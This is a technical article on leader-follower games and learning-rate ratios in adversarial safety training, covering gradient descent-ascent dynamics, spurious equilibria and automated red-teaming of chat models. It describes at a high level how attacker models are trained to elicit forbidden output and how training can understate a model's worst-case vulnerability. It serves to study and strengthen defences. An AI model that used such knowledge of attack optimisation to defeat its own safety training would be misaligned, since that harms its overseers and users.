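# Leader-follower (Stackelberg) games and unequal learning rates in adversarial safety training

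## What is a leader-follower game, and who leads in safety training?

In a leader-follower game, one player commits to a strategy and a second player sees it before choosing a reply. It is also called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in his 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (market form and equilibrium). In his model, one firm sets its output first and a rival then sets its own. In Antoine Cournot's older model, both firms choose at the same time.

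The order of moves affects the result. Suppose the market price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If the first firm leads, it does best to produce 1/2, and the rival's best reply is 1/4. The leader then earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16.

Adversarial safety training also has two sides. A developer trains a model to withstand attacks and optimises whatever produces the attacks. The developer can update both sides together, like Cournot's firms, or treat one as the leader and let the other respond. If the developer later argues that the model is safe against this kind of attack because training has converged, the strength of that argument depends partly on which of the two games the training solved.

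### The loss and the two equilibria

Let x be the leader's strategy, which in most of what follows is the weights of the model that the developer wants to make safe. Let y be the follower's strategy, which is either an attack or the weights of a network that generates attacks. A loss function f(x, y) measures how badly the model does against the attack. The leader minimises f and the follower maximises it, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the game is *zero-sum*.

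A *best response* is a strategy that is optimal for one player while the other player's strategy stays fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair (x\*, y\*) in which each strategy is a best response to the other:

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for every x and y.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This definition treats the players alike, which suits a game where each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

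In the sequential game, the *worst-case loss* φ(x) is the largest value of f(x, y) over all y the follower may choose. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader anticipates that the follower will play a best response, and so picks the x with the smallest φ(x). Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) note in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that such an equilibrium always exists if f is continuous and both strategy sets are closed and bounded. A Nash equilibrium may not exist under these conditions.

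A safety claim is normally a claim about φ(x), because no attack in the permitted set can cause a higher loss. To find φ(x), a developer has to run an *inner maximisation*, a search for the follower's best response within each step of the leader's training. Real searches stop short of the maximum. The *best-response gap* is φ(x) minus the loss that the training adversary achieves against x, and a weak adversary leaves a large gap.

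### A game in which order changes the answer

Suppose one player chooses a number x and the other a number y, both between 0 and 1, and let f(x, y) = (x − y)². The x player wants the two numbers to be close together, and the y player wants them far apart.

If the x player commits first, the y player chooses the end of the interval farther from x, so φ(x) is the larger of x² and (1 − x)². Its smallest value is 1/4, at x = 1/2. If the y player commits first, the x player chooses x = y and the loss is 0. No pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium, because the x player can't do better by moving only when x = y, and then the y player gains by moving away.

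In safety training, x can represent a model and y an attack. A developer who always lets the model respond last might stop at x = y = 0 and record a loss of 0. That figure correctly measures how well a model can do if the attack commits first, but this model's worst-case loss is 1.

In a zero-sum game where x minimizes the loss and y maximizes it, committing first never helps. The value when y commits first, max over y of min over x, is never larger than the value when x commits first, min over x of max over y. The gap between these values can be as large as the full range of the loss function. Jin and colleagues give the example f = sin(x + y), a smooth game with no Nash equilibrium, even a local one. The curvature of f in x always equals its curvature in y, so no point is a minimum for one player and a maximum for the other. The loss is +1 if x commits first and −1 if y does. The leader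 does profit from leading in von Stackelberg's market, but that game is not zero-sum.

### Randomised strategies, and why networks are different

In these games, each player chooses a definite number, which is a *pure* strategy. If players can also randomise, the order no longer matters. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, for games with finitely many options, min-max and max-min are equal when each player can choose a probability distribution and f is the expected loss. In the (x − y)² game, the y player can announce a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. The expected loss is then (x² + (1 − x)²)/2, which is at least 1/4 for every x, so the y player now secures 1/4 even when committing first. Jin and colleagues cite a later extension of the theorem to any continuous f on closed and bounded sets.

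The minimax theorem also has a version for pure strategies, but it requires convex, closed and bounded strategy sets and a loss that is convex in x and concave in y. Neural network weights do not meet these conditions. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, check them for a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. The weights are unbounded, which a developer can fix by capping them. The loss is also not convex-concave in the weights, a problem that comes with using neural networks.

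Randomising over weights instead would in practice mean training many networks and drawing one at random, which Gidel and colleagues dismiss as impractical. Jin and colleagues give a number of networks that is enough to bring the leader within ε of the randomised value, and this number grows in proportion to the number of parameters the follower controls. Fewer may be enough, but the bound is not much help when the attacker has billions of parameters.

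A loss that is badly behaved in the weights can still be well behaved in the functions or distributions that the networks represent. For a class of such games, Gidel and colleagues prove that a single pair of networks can reach an approximate equilibrium between players of limited capacity. Similarly, if we write each language model as a table of probabilities over prompts or replies of bounded length, the expected loss is linear in each table, so in theory it doesn't matter which model commits first. But developers train weights rather than tables, so whether the order matters in practice remains open unless someone shows that the networks are flexible enough.

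### Local equilibria and learning rates

Finding a global equilibrium of either kind is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every instance. Theorists therefore study local versions, which compare a point only with its neighbours. A *local Nash equilibrium* satisfies the Nash inequalities within some small distance. A point is a local Nash equilibrium if both gradients of f are zero there, f curves upward in x, and f curves downward in y.

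The corresponding test for a *strict local Stackelberg equilibrium* also requires zero gradients and downward curvature in y. But in place of the leader's own curvature it requires that

f_xx − f_xy (f_yy)⁻¹ f_yx

be positive (positive definite, if x has several dimensions), where the subscripts denote second derivatives. This is the curvature that the leader faces once the follower's adjustment counts too. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, call such a point a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

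Jin and colleagues give the example f = −x² + 5xy − y² at the point (0, 0). With y fixed at 0, the loss is −x², so the leader can lower it by changing x, and the point is not a Nash equilibrium. But if the follower responds by moving to y = 5x/2, the loss becomes 5.25x², so a leader who foresees this keeps x at 0. The formula gives −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, which is positive, so the point passes the Stackelberg test. Every point that passes the strict Nash test also passes the Stackelberg test, because the follower's adjustment can only raise the curvature.

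A local test can miss the global answer. In the (x − y)² game, the leader's best choice is x = 1/2, with the follower at 0 or 1. At (1/2, 0) the gradient in x is 1, and a learner following it would slide towards 0. The leader should still choose 1/2 because the follower can jump to 1, a move that a test confined to nearby strategies leaves out.

The usual training method is *gradient descent-ascent*, in which the leader steps down the gradient of f and the follower steps up it:

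x ← x − γ ∇ₓf(x, y)
y ← y + τγ ∇ᵧf(x, y)

Here γ is the leader's learning rate and τ, the *timescale ratio*, is the follower's learning rate divided by the leader's. The players learn at the same rate when τ = 1. When τ is large, the follower nearly settles before the leader has moved far, which approximates an inner maximisation without running one separately. Jin and colleagues observe that, for small steps, a ratio of τ amounts to taking τ follower steps for every leader step. The ratio also affects which points the training can converge to.

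A separate choice is between *concurrent* training, which updates both players in every iteration, and *alternating* training, which freezes one while the other trains for many steps. Taking turns does not by itself produce a leader. If each player in the (x − y)² game responds in full to the last move, x moves to y's end of the interval, y moves to the opposite end, and this repeats forever. To choose 1/2, the leader has to anticipate the follower's response.

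### When the attacker has other aims

Many contests are *general-sum*, meaning that the players' losses are not exact opposites. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), an early application of leader-follower games to machine learning, modelled one such contest between an email provider and spammers. Spammers want profit, which is not the exact opposite of the provider's goal of catching spam without losing real mail.

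In Brückner and Scheffer's game, the provider commits to a filter. The sender sees it and alters future emails, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance each email's features move. The provider chooses the filter anticipating the sender's reply and, if several replies are equally good for the sender, assumes the one worst for the provider. Two-level problems like this are NP-hard even when all their objectives and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer found a manageable case by assuming, among other things, that the sender's loss is convex. The sender's best reply in feature space is then unique, and it shifts each email along the filter's weight vector.

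Training language models raises the same issue. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by driving the chat model into gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for getting the model to answer harmful requests and deflect harmless ones.

In a safety argument, the zero-sum version still has the advantage that the harm to the leader cannot exceed φ(x) for any attack in the permitted set, whatever the attacker's goal. But the leader may give up useful performance to guard against attacks that nobody has a motive to make.

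### Three kinds of safety training

In *robustness training*, x is typically an image classifier and y is a perturbation, a small change to the input that makes the classifier mislabel it. The follower searches for a perturbation separately for each image, usually within a fixed limit on its size.

In *automated red-teaming*, an attacker model tries to make a chat model produce forbidden output. The attacker rewrites a seed request into a prompt, the chat model replies, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the exchange. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed according to the judge. Developers generally mix in harmless requests and penalise the chat model for refusing them, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

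In *verifier training*, an untrusted prover submits a claim with an argument for it, and the verifier, which is the model to make safe, accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Soundness covers all provers, including those not used in training, so it must hold against the prover's best response.

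### Who speaks first and who commits first

The leader is the player who commits to a strategy first, even if the other player sends the first message. In all three settings the attacker's message comes first: the altered image before the label, the prompt before the reply, the argument before the verdict. But a model with fixed weights leads, because its weights settle how it will reply to every possible prompt before any particular prompt arrives. Similarly, a bank that publishes its lending rules has committed before anyone applies, although it sends each decision letter after the application.

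The two orders can give different values. Suppose a student and a poisoner send a chat model the same chemistry question in the same words, and the model cannot tell them apart. It should answer the student and refuse the poisoner, and a wrong reply has a loss of 1. If the model knew who was asking, it could choose the right reply each time and the loss would be 0. With fixed weights, it treats both prompts the same way. Always answering gives a loss of 1 against the poisoner, always refusing gives a loss of 1 against the student, and choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1/2 in either case. The two orders would give the same value only if the model could give each case its own best reply. An analysis that takes the order of moves from the order of messages can therefore assume that a model makes distinctions its weights do not make.

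Papers on language models often mix commitment order with the order of turns in a conversation. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes its objective with the attacker's choice on the outside and the defender's on the inside, which is the follower's position. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) does the same, on the grounds that the defender sees the prompt before replying. This is a fair description of a conversation, and it makes the defender's best response the inner problem. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) uses commitment order when it calls the defender a leader who commits to a safety policy. But its formal game derives the lead from turns in the chat, with the defender's reply coming before the attacker's next prompt.

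Commitment order is the relevant order for a deployed model. The developer fixes the weights at release. Attackers can then query the model as often as their resources allow, or download it if the weights are public, and keep the attacks that work. They are responding to a particular x, so the released model is the leader however the developer trained it.

Brückner and Scheffer made the equivalent point about spam filters. They argued that a Nash strategy is safe for the learner only if the adversary also plays one, the equilibrium is unique, and the adversary knows nothing about the filter in advance. The last condition fails if the adversary can probe the filter. They also rejected earlier models that made the data generator the leader, because an attacker would then have to disclose the attack before the learner committed to anything.

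One objection is that real attackers see only part of what the developer has fixed. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) address this in a related setting in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. They build on security games, in which a defender commits to a randomised patrol schedule and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. The US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such schedules. Kim and colleagues apply the idea to audits of training data, where the defender commits to an audit policy rather than a set of weights. They concede that attackers will not see the whole policy, but argue that assuming they observe it is conservative, because a policy that holds up under partial leakage probably holds up in milder conditions. The same reasoning applies to weights, at least for φ(x), because an attacker with less information can do no better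 than one who knows everything.

Developers can also patch a model after an attack appears, which lets them move second against that one attack. But the patched model is a new commitment that attackers can probe in the same way, and the patch doesn't fix copies of the old weights that people have already downloaded.

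## How can simultaneous training settle on the wrong answer, or on none?

A released model is the leader, but its developer doesn't have to train it as one. The simplest method is gradient descent-ascent with equal learning rates (τ = 1). It needs no inner search and is a natural choice when both players are the same kind of network, as in language-model self-play.

When a single network trains on a single loss, gradient descent settles at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, provided the steps are small enough, the loss is smooth and grows without bound as the weights grow, and some mild further conditions hold. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) shows that no similar guarantee holds in general for two players. When both players train at the same speed, they can circle a solution forever, or stop where the attacker has missed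 better attacks close to the one it is using.

### A game in which training never arrives

Let the loss be f = xy, where x and y can be any real numbers. The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). Because f is linear in each variable, it is convex in x and concave in y, so the order of moves makes no difference. Any failure to reach the equilibrium therefore comes from the training method rather than the game.

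With step size η, simultaneous updates are

x ← x − ηy
y ← y + ηx

where both right-hand sides use the old values. If we square the two new values and add them, the terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

(x² + y²) after the step = (1 + η²) × (x² + y²) before it.

The squared distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018, *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*). With η = 0.1, the distance is about 1.64 times its starting value after 100 steps. The pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps, and the recorded loss swings between positive and negative by increasing amounts.

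Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain this geometrically. With infinitely small steps, the players would follow a circle around the solution. A step of finite size follows the tangent to that circle, so it lands slightly outside. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but can't reverse it. If the steps shrink quickly enough during training, the spiral approaches a circle whose size depends on the starting point.

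Suppose the developer now limits both numbers to between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss φ(x) is then |x|, and the safe choice is x = 0. Training drifts out to the limits and keeps circling there, so φ(x) swings between 0 and 1. The released model's safety therefore depends on when the developer happens to stop training.

### Taking turns, averaging and looking ahead

With alternating updates, the y player moves after the x player and uses the new value of x instead of the old one. This still counts as concurrent training in the sense used earlier, because both players move in every iteration, but it stops the growth. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy now stays constant, which for η below 2 keeps the pair on an ellipse around the solution. The players therefore stay within a bounded distance of the solution without reaching it. With η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, and the largest distance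 from the solution is only about 5% more than the smallest. Bailey and colleagues prove the same kind of result for all unconstrained zero-sum games that are linear in each player's strategy, provided the steps aren't too large.

The average of all the positions does converge. Each update changes x by −η times the current y, so the y values sum to the total change in x divided by −η. The total change stays bounded, so after T rounds the average y is at most a constant divided by T in absolute value. The same argument works for x.

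This is an instance of a classic result about *regret*, which is how much better the best fixed strategy would have done than a player's actual choices against the same opponent. In convex-concave games, average play converges to an equilibrium if both players' regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Bailey and colleagues show that a player who takes alternating gradient steps of any fixed size has bounded regret, whatever the opponent does. With simultaneous updates and a fixed step size on f = xy, even the average diverges, because the total change grows exponentially. To get a useful bound on regret, simultaneous players need steps that shrink over time or a step size chosen for the length of the run.

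It isn't clear how much a guarantee about the average supports a safety argument. If the loss is convex in the weights, the worst-case loss of the averaged weights is no higher than the average of the worst-case losses during training. Without convexity, the averaged network may be worse than every network that went into the average. The developer would normally release the *last iterate*, the weights when training stops, but Daskalakis and Panageas note that guarantees for step-by-step updates typically covered only the average, even in convex-concave games.

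Other methods make the last iterate converge on f = xy by using an estimate of the next gradient. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original position. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for η below 1. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent has a similar effect by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Noise in the gradients can prevent these methods from converging even in games this simple, unless the developer also reduces the noise or adjusts the step sizes. The methods can also make the second failure more likely.

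### Coming to rest where the attacker has not finished

*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) constructs a family of examples that includes the loss f = ½x² + xy + ¼y². The gradient is x + y for the leader and x + ½y for the attacker, and both are zero only at (0, 0). With x fixed at 0, the loss is ¼y². The attacker wants to maximize this loss, but it is smallest at y = 0, so moving y in either direction would be better for the attacker. The origin is therefore neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium.

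Training at τ = 1 converges there anyway. With small steps the players follow

dx/dt = −x − y
dy/dt = x + ½y

The matrix of coefficients has trace −½ and determinant ½. In two dimensions, a negative trace and a positive determinant mean that every path leads to the origin. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to the origin shrinks roughly tenfold every 100 steps.

The model's adjustments during training keep the attacker from finding better attacks. When the attacker's y drifts above 0, the model, as leader, responds by lowering x towards −y. At x = −y the attacker's gradient is −½y, which points back towards 0. If the developer then freezes x at 0 for release, the gradient becomes ½y and points away from 0, so the attacker can do better by moving away.

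Suppose the permitted attacks run from y = −1 to y = 3. At the end of training, the recorded loss and both gradients are 0. But the worst-case loss, φ(0), is 2.25, which an attacker gets by choosing y = 3. If the attacker restarts from y = 0.01 against the frozen model, with the same step size of 0.1, it reaches y = 3 in 117 steps. A leader who anticipated this would have chosen x = −½, where the worst-case loss is 0.875. Training has therefore understated the risk and produced the wrong model, and the training curves don't distinguish this run from a successful one.

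In this game, the origin stops being stable once the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader. Daskalakis and Panageas, and Mazumdar and colleagues, show that when the players learn at equal speed, training in other games can also settle at stable points that are not equilibria. Both papers assume that the loss is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes at a bounded rate, and that the steps are small. Under these assumptions, every point in a zero-sum game that passes the strict local Nash test attracts nearby runs, and runs from almost every starting point avoid the unstable critical points. If training converges, it has therefore almost certainly reached a stable point, though that point may not be an equilibrium. Both papers use examples to prove that stable points can fail to be equilibria, so their results don't show how often this happens when the players are neural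 networks.

Some of these examples are less worrying than they look, because the two papers use the Nash test. Daskalakis and Panageas use f = −⅛x² − ½y² + 0.6xy, for which training converges to (0, 0). This point fails the Nash test but passes the Stackelberg test, with a value of −0.25 + 0.36 = 0.11, as does the origin in the earlier example −x² + 5xy − y². It is therefore a good place for training to stop if the safety argument is about a model that leads. Points that also fail the Stackelberg test are the worrying ones.

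Methods that prevent cycling can be more prone to settling on a wrong answer. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that, for small steps, every stable point of ordinary gradient descent-ascent is also stable under the optimistic version, which has additional stable points. For example, in f = ½x² + ½y² + 4xy, only the optimistic version converges to the origin, where the attacker is again at a minimum of its own objective.

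They also ran both methods from 10,000 random starting points on a polynomial game with one local Nash equilibrium. Ordinary gradient descent-ascent reached it in 78% of runs, compared with 35.4% for the optimistic version. Most of the optimistic runs ended at critical points that were not local Nash equilibria. In a second game, with five variables for each player and an equilibrium placed at the origin, the optimistic version reached the equilibrium from 87% of starting points, compared with 79.3% for the ordinary version. Neither method is clearly more reliable, and both games are artificial.

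### Cycles that trap almost every method

The f = xy cycle depends on an exact balance that a small change to the loss would break, but Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) show in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that such a change can make things worse. They study a large family of methods that includes gradient descent-ascent, extragradient and optimistic updates, along with alternating versions and versions in which each player takes a fixed number of steps per round. They assume noisy gradients, step sizes that shrink to zero, and some conditions that keep training from running off to infinity.

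Under these assumptions, all the methods eventually follow the path the players would take with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Suppose there is an attractor, a set that all nearby paths of this kind approach. A run that starts close enough to the attractor will then converge to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, provided the steps are small enough. The attractor may contain no critical points.

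Their simplest example is f = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴), where ε is a small positive number. The extra term pushes the players outwards near the origin and inwards far from it, so they end up on a loop close to a circle of radius 1.15. Extragradient, which solves f = xy, also ends up on this loop.

The leader's best choice in this game is x = 0, where the attacker's best replies are y = 1 and y = −1 and the worst-case loss is ε/4, or 0.0025 when ε = 0.01. As training cycles, x reaches about 1.15, where the worst-case loss is about 4.3. As in the (x − y)² game, gradient training can't stay at the leader's solution, because the gradient in x at (0, 1) is 1. Training can therefore fail to settle even when the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium.

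In a second example, an unstable loop surrounds a stable critical point near (0.08, 0.4) and repels runs that come close. This point is spurious, although Hsieh and colleagues call it desirable. The second derivative of their loss in y is about 0.37 there, so the attacker is at a local minimum. The example still shows that a stable point can be very hard to reach. Hsieh and colleagues also find that the long-run average of play can halt at points that are not critical, so the guarantee for averages does not carry over from convex-concave games.

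The theorems require shrinking steps, but simulations on the same two examples showed similar behaviour with constant steps. Adaptive methods such as Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, also failed in these simulations. The paper leaves open whether such loops occur in large-scale training, and its examples don't show that these methods always fail.

### Can a better method fix this?

Letcher asks whether any update rule could avoid all these failures. He calls a method *reasonable* if it stops only at critical points and, from almost every starting point, avoids strict maxima, where each player could lower its own loss by moving in any direction. He calls a method *global* if it always stays bounded and converges in games where every player's loss is smooth, has no degenerate critical points, and grows without bound as the weights do. Gradient descent is global when there is only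 one player.

Letcher proves that no method for two players is both reasonable and global. The proof constructs a game whose only critical point is a strict maximum, so a method must diverge to infinite loss, converge to that maximum, stop where the gradient is non-zero, or keep moving forever. In a modified game, the only critical point is a strict minimum, but the region from which training reaches it can be arbitrarily small. For any fixed distribution of starting points, a reasonable method can therefore fail with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

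These games are not quite zero-sum. Each player has a private term in its loss, as when each network also pays a penalty on its own weights, and only the interaction between the players sums to zero. Letcher could not have used a fully zero-sum game, because both losses can't grow without bound if one is the negative of the other. For the zero-sum case he has a narrower result about

f = xy − ½x² + ½y² + ¼x⁴ − ¼y⁴.

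Several existing methods, including alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates, almost surely keep cycling in this game at small learning rates. The proof doesn't extend to every reasonable method.

There is therefore no general *measure of progress*, meaning a continuous quantity with a lower bound that falls at every step until training stops. With one player, the loss is such a measure. In Letcher's games, no such measure exists for a reasonable method that stays bounded, so a developer can't monitor training with a curve that is guaranteed to fall.

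Whether Letcher's theorem applies to leader-follower training depends on the definition of "reasonable". In the zero-sum game above, φ(x) is smallest at x = 0, where the attacker's best replies are again 1 and −1 and the loss is 1/4. The gradient in x at (0, 1) is 1, so a method that stopped there would count as unreasonable, even though x = 0 is the leader's best choice. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for methods that stop only where the gradients vanish, but not for a method that computes φ(x) in full and minimises it. Hsieh and colleagues likewise exclude methods that can use an exact best response.

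In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) consider players with limited strategy sets and study points from which no player can improve, to first order, by a small permitted move. The spurious origin in ½x² + xy + ¼y² meets this weak requirement. They construct a quadratic zero-sum game, in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1, where these points form a closed loop plus one isolated point. They prove that no continuous, deterministic update rule can both leave every such point fixed and draw all starting points steadily towards the set.

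The space of strategies is a solid box, and the rule would have to press it onto a set containing a ring without moving the ring. This is impossible for the same reason that a rubber sheet can't be pressed onto its own rim without tearing. The obstacle remains when the game changes slightly, so it doesn't depend on one exact formula. The theorem applies to gradient descent-ascent with limits on the strategies, and to extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, but not to randomised methods or methods that aim for only some of the points. A particular run may still converge, since the theorem rules out only a uniform guarantee for the whole set.

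Such points are also hard to compute. Soleymani and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Bernasconi and co-authors that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard for quadratic losses on a box. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one.

Global convergence holds in some restricted classes of game. Letcher lists several, including zero-sum games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and games that satisfy the two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which a player's gradient is zero only where that player is already at a best response. None of the classes he lists covers generative adversarial networks.

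## What does a faster follower guarantee?

The simplest way to give training a leader and a follower is to raise the follower's learning rate. This changes only the learning-rate ratio τ in ordinary gradient descent-ascent. Once τ is large enough, training no longer settles at a spurious stable point, and runs that come close enough to a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium converge to it. Both results apply only near such points. Elsewhere, training may still cycle, and the follower may still miss the worst attack.

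### How the ratio decides which points are stable

Suppose training is close to a critical point, and let x and y measure the distance from it. For small steps, the players then follow

dx/dt = −f_xx x − f_xy y
dy/dt = τ(f_yx x + f_yy y)

The matrix of coefficients is the *Jacobian* of the training dynamics. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the critical point is stable and attracts nearby runs. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, almost all nearby runs move away.

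When τ is very large, the eigenvalues fall into two groups. One group is close to τ times the eigenvalues of f_yy and describes the follower hurrying to its best response while the leader barely moves. These eigenvalues are negative if f curves downward in y. The other group describes the leader's slower movement once the follower has caught up. After the leader moves by x, the follower's best nearby response is y = −(f_yy)⁻¹ f_yx x, and substituting this into the leader's equation gives

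dx/dt = −(f_xx − f_xy (f_yy)⁻¹ f_yx) x

The expression in brackets, called a *Schur complement*, is the curvature from the test for a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. So with a fast enough follower, the conditions for stability are the same as those in the test. Every strict local Nash equilibrium also passes this test.

Jin and colleagues prove that, in general, every strict local Stackelberg equilibrium is stable as τ → ∞, and the only other points that can be stable are those where f_yy is singular (the follower's curvature vanishes in some direction). Fiez and Ratliff point out that control theorists already had an equivalent result for physical systems with fast and slow parts. But nobody can train with an infinite ratio, so a developer needs to know whether a finite one is enough.

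### A game that needs a ratio above 2

Let f = −½x² + xy − ¼y². The follower's gradient is x − ½y, so the best response to x is y = 2x. Substituting this into f gives φ(x) = −½x² + 2x² − x² = ½x², which the leader minimizes by choosing x = 0. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0 the loss is −½x² and any move by the leader lowers it.

With small steps, training follows

dx/dt = x − y
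dy/dt = τ(x − ½y)

The matrix has trace 1 − τ/2 and determinant τ/2. The determinant is always positive, so the origin is stable exactly when the trace is negative, which requires τ > 2. Runs spiral away from the leader's best choice at τ = 1, spiral in toward it at τ = 4, and approach it without spiralling when τ is above about 11.7.

The spurious point in ½x² + xy + ¼y² attracts runs when τ is below 2 and repels them when τ is above 2, the reverse of the equilibrium in the game above. This is because flipping the sign of y turns its training equations into the ones above with time running backwards. With τ = 1, training fails in both games, since it leaves the equilibrium in one and settles at a non-equilibrium in the other. Any τ above 2 corrects both failures.

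In the game f = −½ax² + bxy − ½cy², with a and c positive and b² greater than ac, the trace is a − τc, so the follower has to learn more than a/c times as fast as the leader. The constant a measures how strongly the leader's own gradient pushes it away from the equilibrium, and c measures how sharply the loss peaks for the follower. The follower returns more slowly to a flatter peak, so it needs a higher learning rate to compensate.

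### What holds at a finite ratio

Fiez and Ratliff extend this to games with any number of parameters. They consider critical points where neither f_yy nor the Schur complement is singular. Such a point is stable for all τ above some finite τ\* if and only if it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. If a point is stable at τ = 1 but is not a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium, it is unstable for all τ above some finite τ₀. Strict local Nash equilibria are stable at every τ.

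The proof for τ\* relies on eigenvalues changing continuously with τ. A point can gain or lose stability only when the real part of an eigenvalue reaches zero. Fiez and Ratliff construct a polynomial in τ that is zero wherever this happens, so τ\* is its largest positive root, or zero if it has none. Their formula for τ₀ is less precise, and a spurious point may become unstable well before τ reaches τ₀.

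The threshold for τ depends on the game, so these results are consistent with another theorem by Jin and colleagues, which states that for any fixed τ, some game has a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium that is unstable, and some other game has a stable point that is not an equilibrium for either order of play. In the example above, a/c can be as large as we like, so no single ratio is safe for every loss.

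In practice, a developer can't calculate τ\* for a neural network. The calculation needs the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which the developer hasn't found yet. It also needs the eigenvalues of a matrix with one row for each pair of leader and follower parameters, which is a trillion rows for two networks with a million weights each. The developer can try several ratios and see whether the outcome changes, but getting the same outcome doesn't prove that all the ratios exceed the threshold.

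Fiez and Ratliff also simulated a game with four variables and three critical points, one of them spurious. From the same starting point, training reached the spurious point with τ = 0.75, circled it with τ = 2, and reached a local Nash equilibrium with τ = 5 and τ = 12. In another game, all the stable points were genuine equilibria, but τ affected which one training reached. From one starting point, training went to a distant Nash equilibrium with τ = 1 and to a closer Stackelberg equilibrium with larger values of τ. Two developers who differ only in their choice of τ may therefore release different models that both pass the local test.

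### Three ways to make a follower

Raising the follower's learning rate is the method that needs the least computation, since each round still needs only one gradient for each player. The theory comes from Vivek Borkar's 1997 work on stochastic approximation with two timescales, in which both learning rates shrink but the leader's shrinks faster, so the ratio of the follower's rate to the leader's grows without limit. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), Heusel and colleagues applied this theory to generative adversarial networks, with the discriminator as the faster learner.

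Heusel and colleagues describe the result as convergence to a local Nash equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff object that this holds only for runs that start near such an equilibrium, because the proof assumes the stability it would need to establish. In the game with τ\* = 2, for example, a fast follower brings training to the origin, which is a Stackelberg but not a Nash equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff also show that with noisy gradients and suitably shrinking steps, a fixed ratio above τ\* is enough for local convergence, so the ratio need not keep growing. This is useful because a leader whose learning rate shrinks much faster than the follower's can stop making progress.

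In the second method, a nested inner loop, the follower takes many steps, or searches until it finds a maximum, before each leader step. Jin and colleagues prove that if each search comes within a small tolerance of the true maximum, the leader's training approaches points where φ is nearly flat, up to an error that depends on the tolerance. The guarantee doesn't require concavity in y. But finding the maximum is hard in general, and each leader step requires as many follower gradients as the search uses.

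If the follower's loop takes a few small steps from where it last stopped, it does little more than a higher learning rate would. The loop can also find maxima far from the current attack if it restarts from several places or compares different kinds of attacks.

The third method changes the leader's gradient. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff include the follower's expected reaction when they calculate how a change in x affects the leader's loss. In a zero-sum game, the leader then descends

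f_x − f_xy (f_yy)⁻¹ f_y

instead of f_x alone. In the game f = −½x² + xy − ¼y², this expression equals x for every value of y, which is exactly the slope of φ. The origin is therefore stable at any ratio. In the game with the spurious point, the expression is −x, so the leader moves away from the origin at any ratio. In other games the follower's reaction is only approximately linear, and Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff still require the leader to learn more slowly.

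The drawback is that the method uses the inverse of f_yy. At every update, the developer has to solve a system of linear equations with one unknown for each follower parameter, which takes a lot of computation when the attacker is large. The method also fails where f_yy is singular, which is everywhere for f = xy.

The added term also shows why a fast follower is enough in zero-sum games. At a best response away from the limits, f_y is zero, so the term vanishes and the ordinary gradient gives the slope of φ. This argument doesn't carry over to general-sum games, where the leader's loss can still change with y at the follower's optimum.

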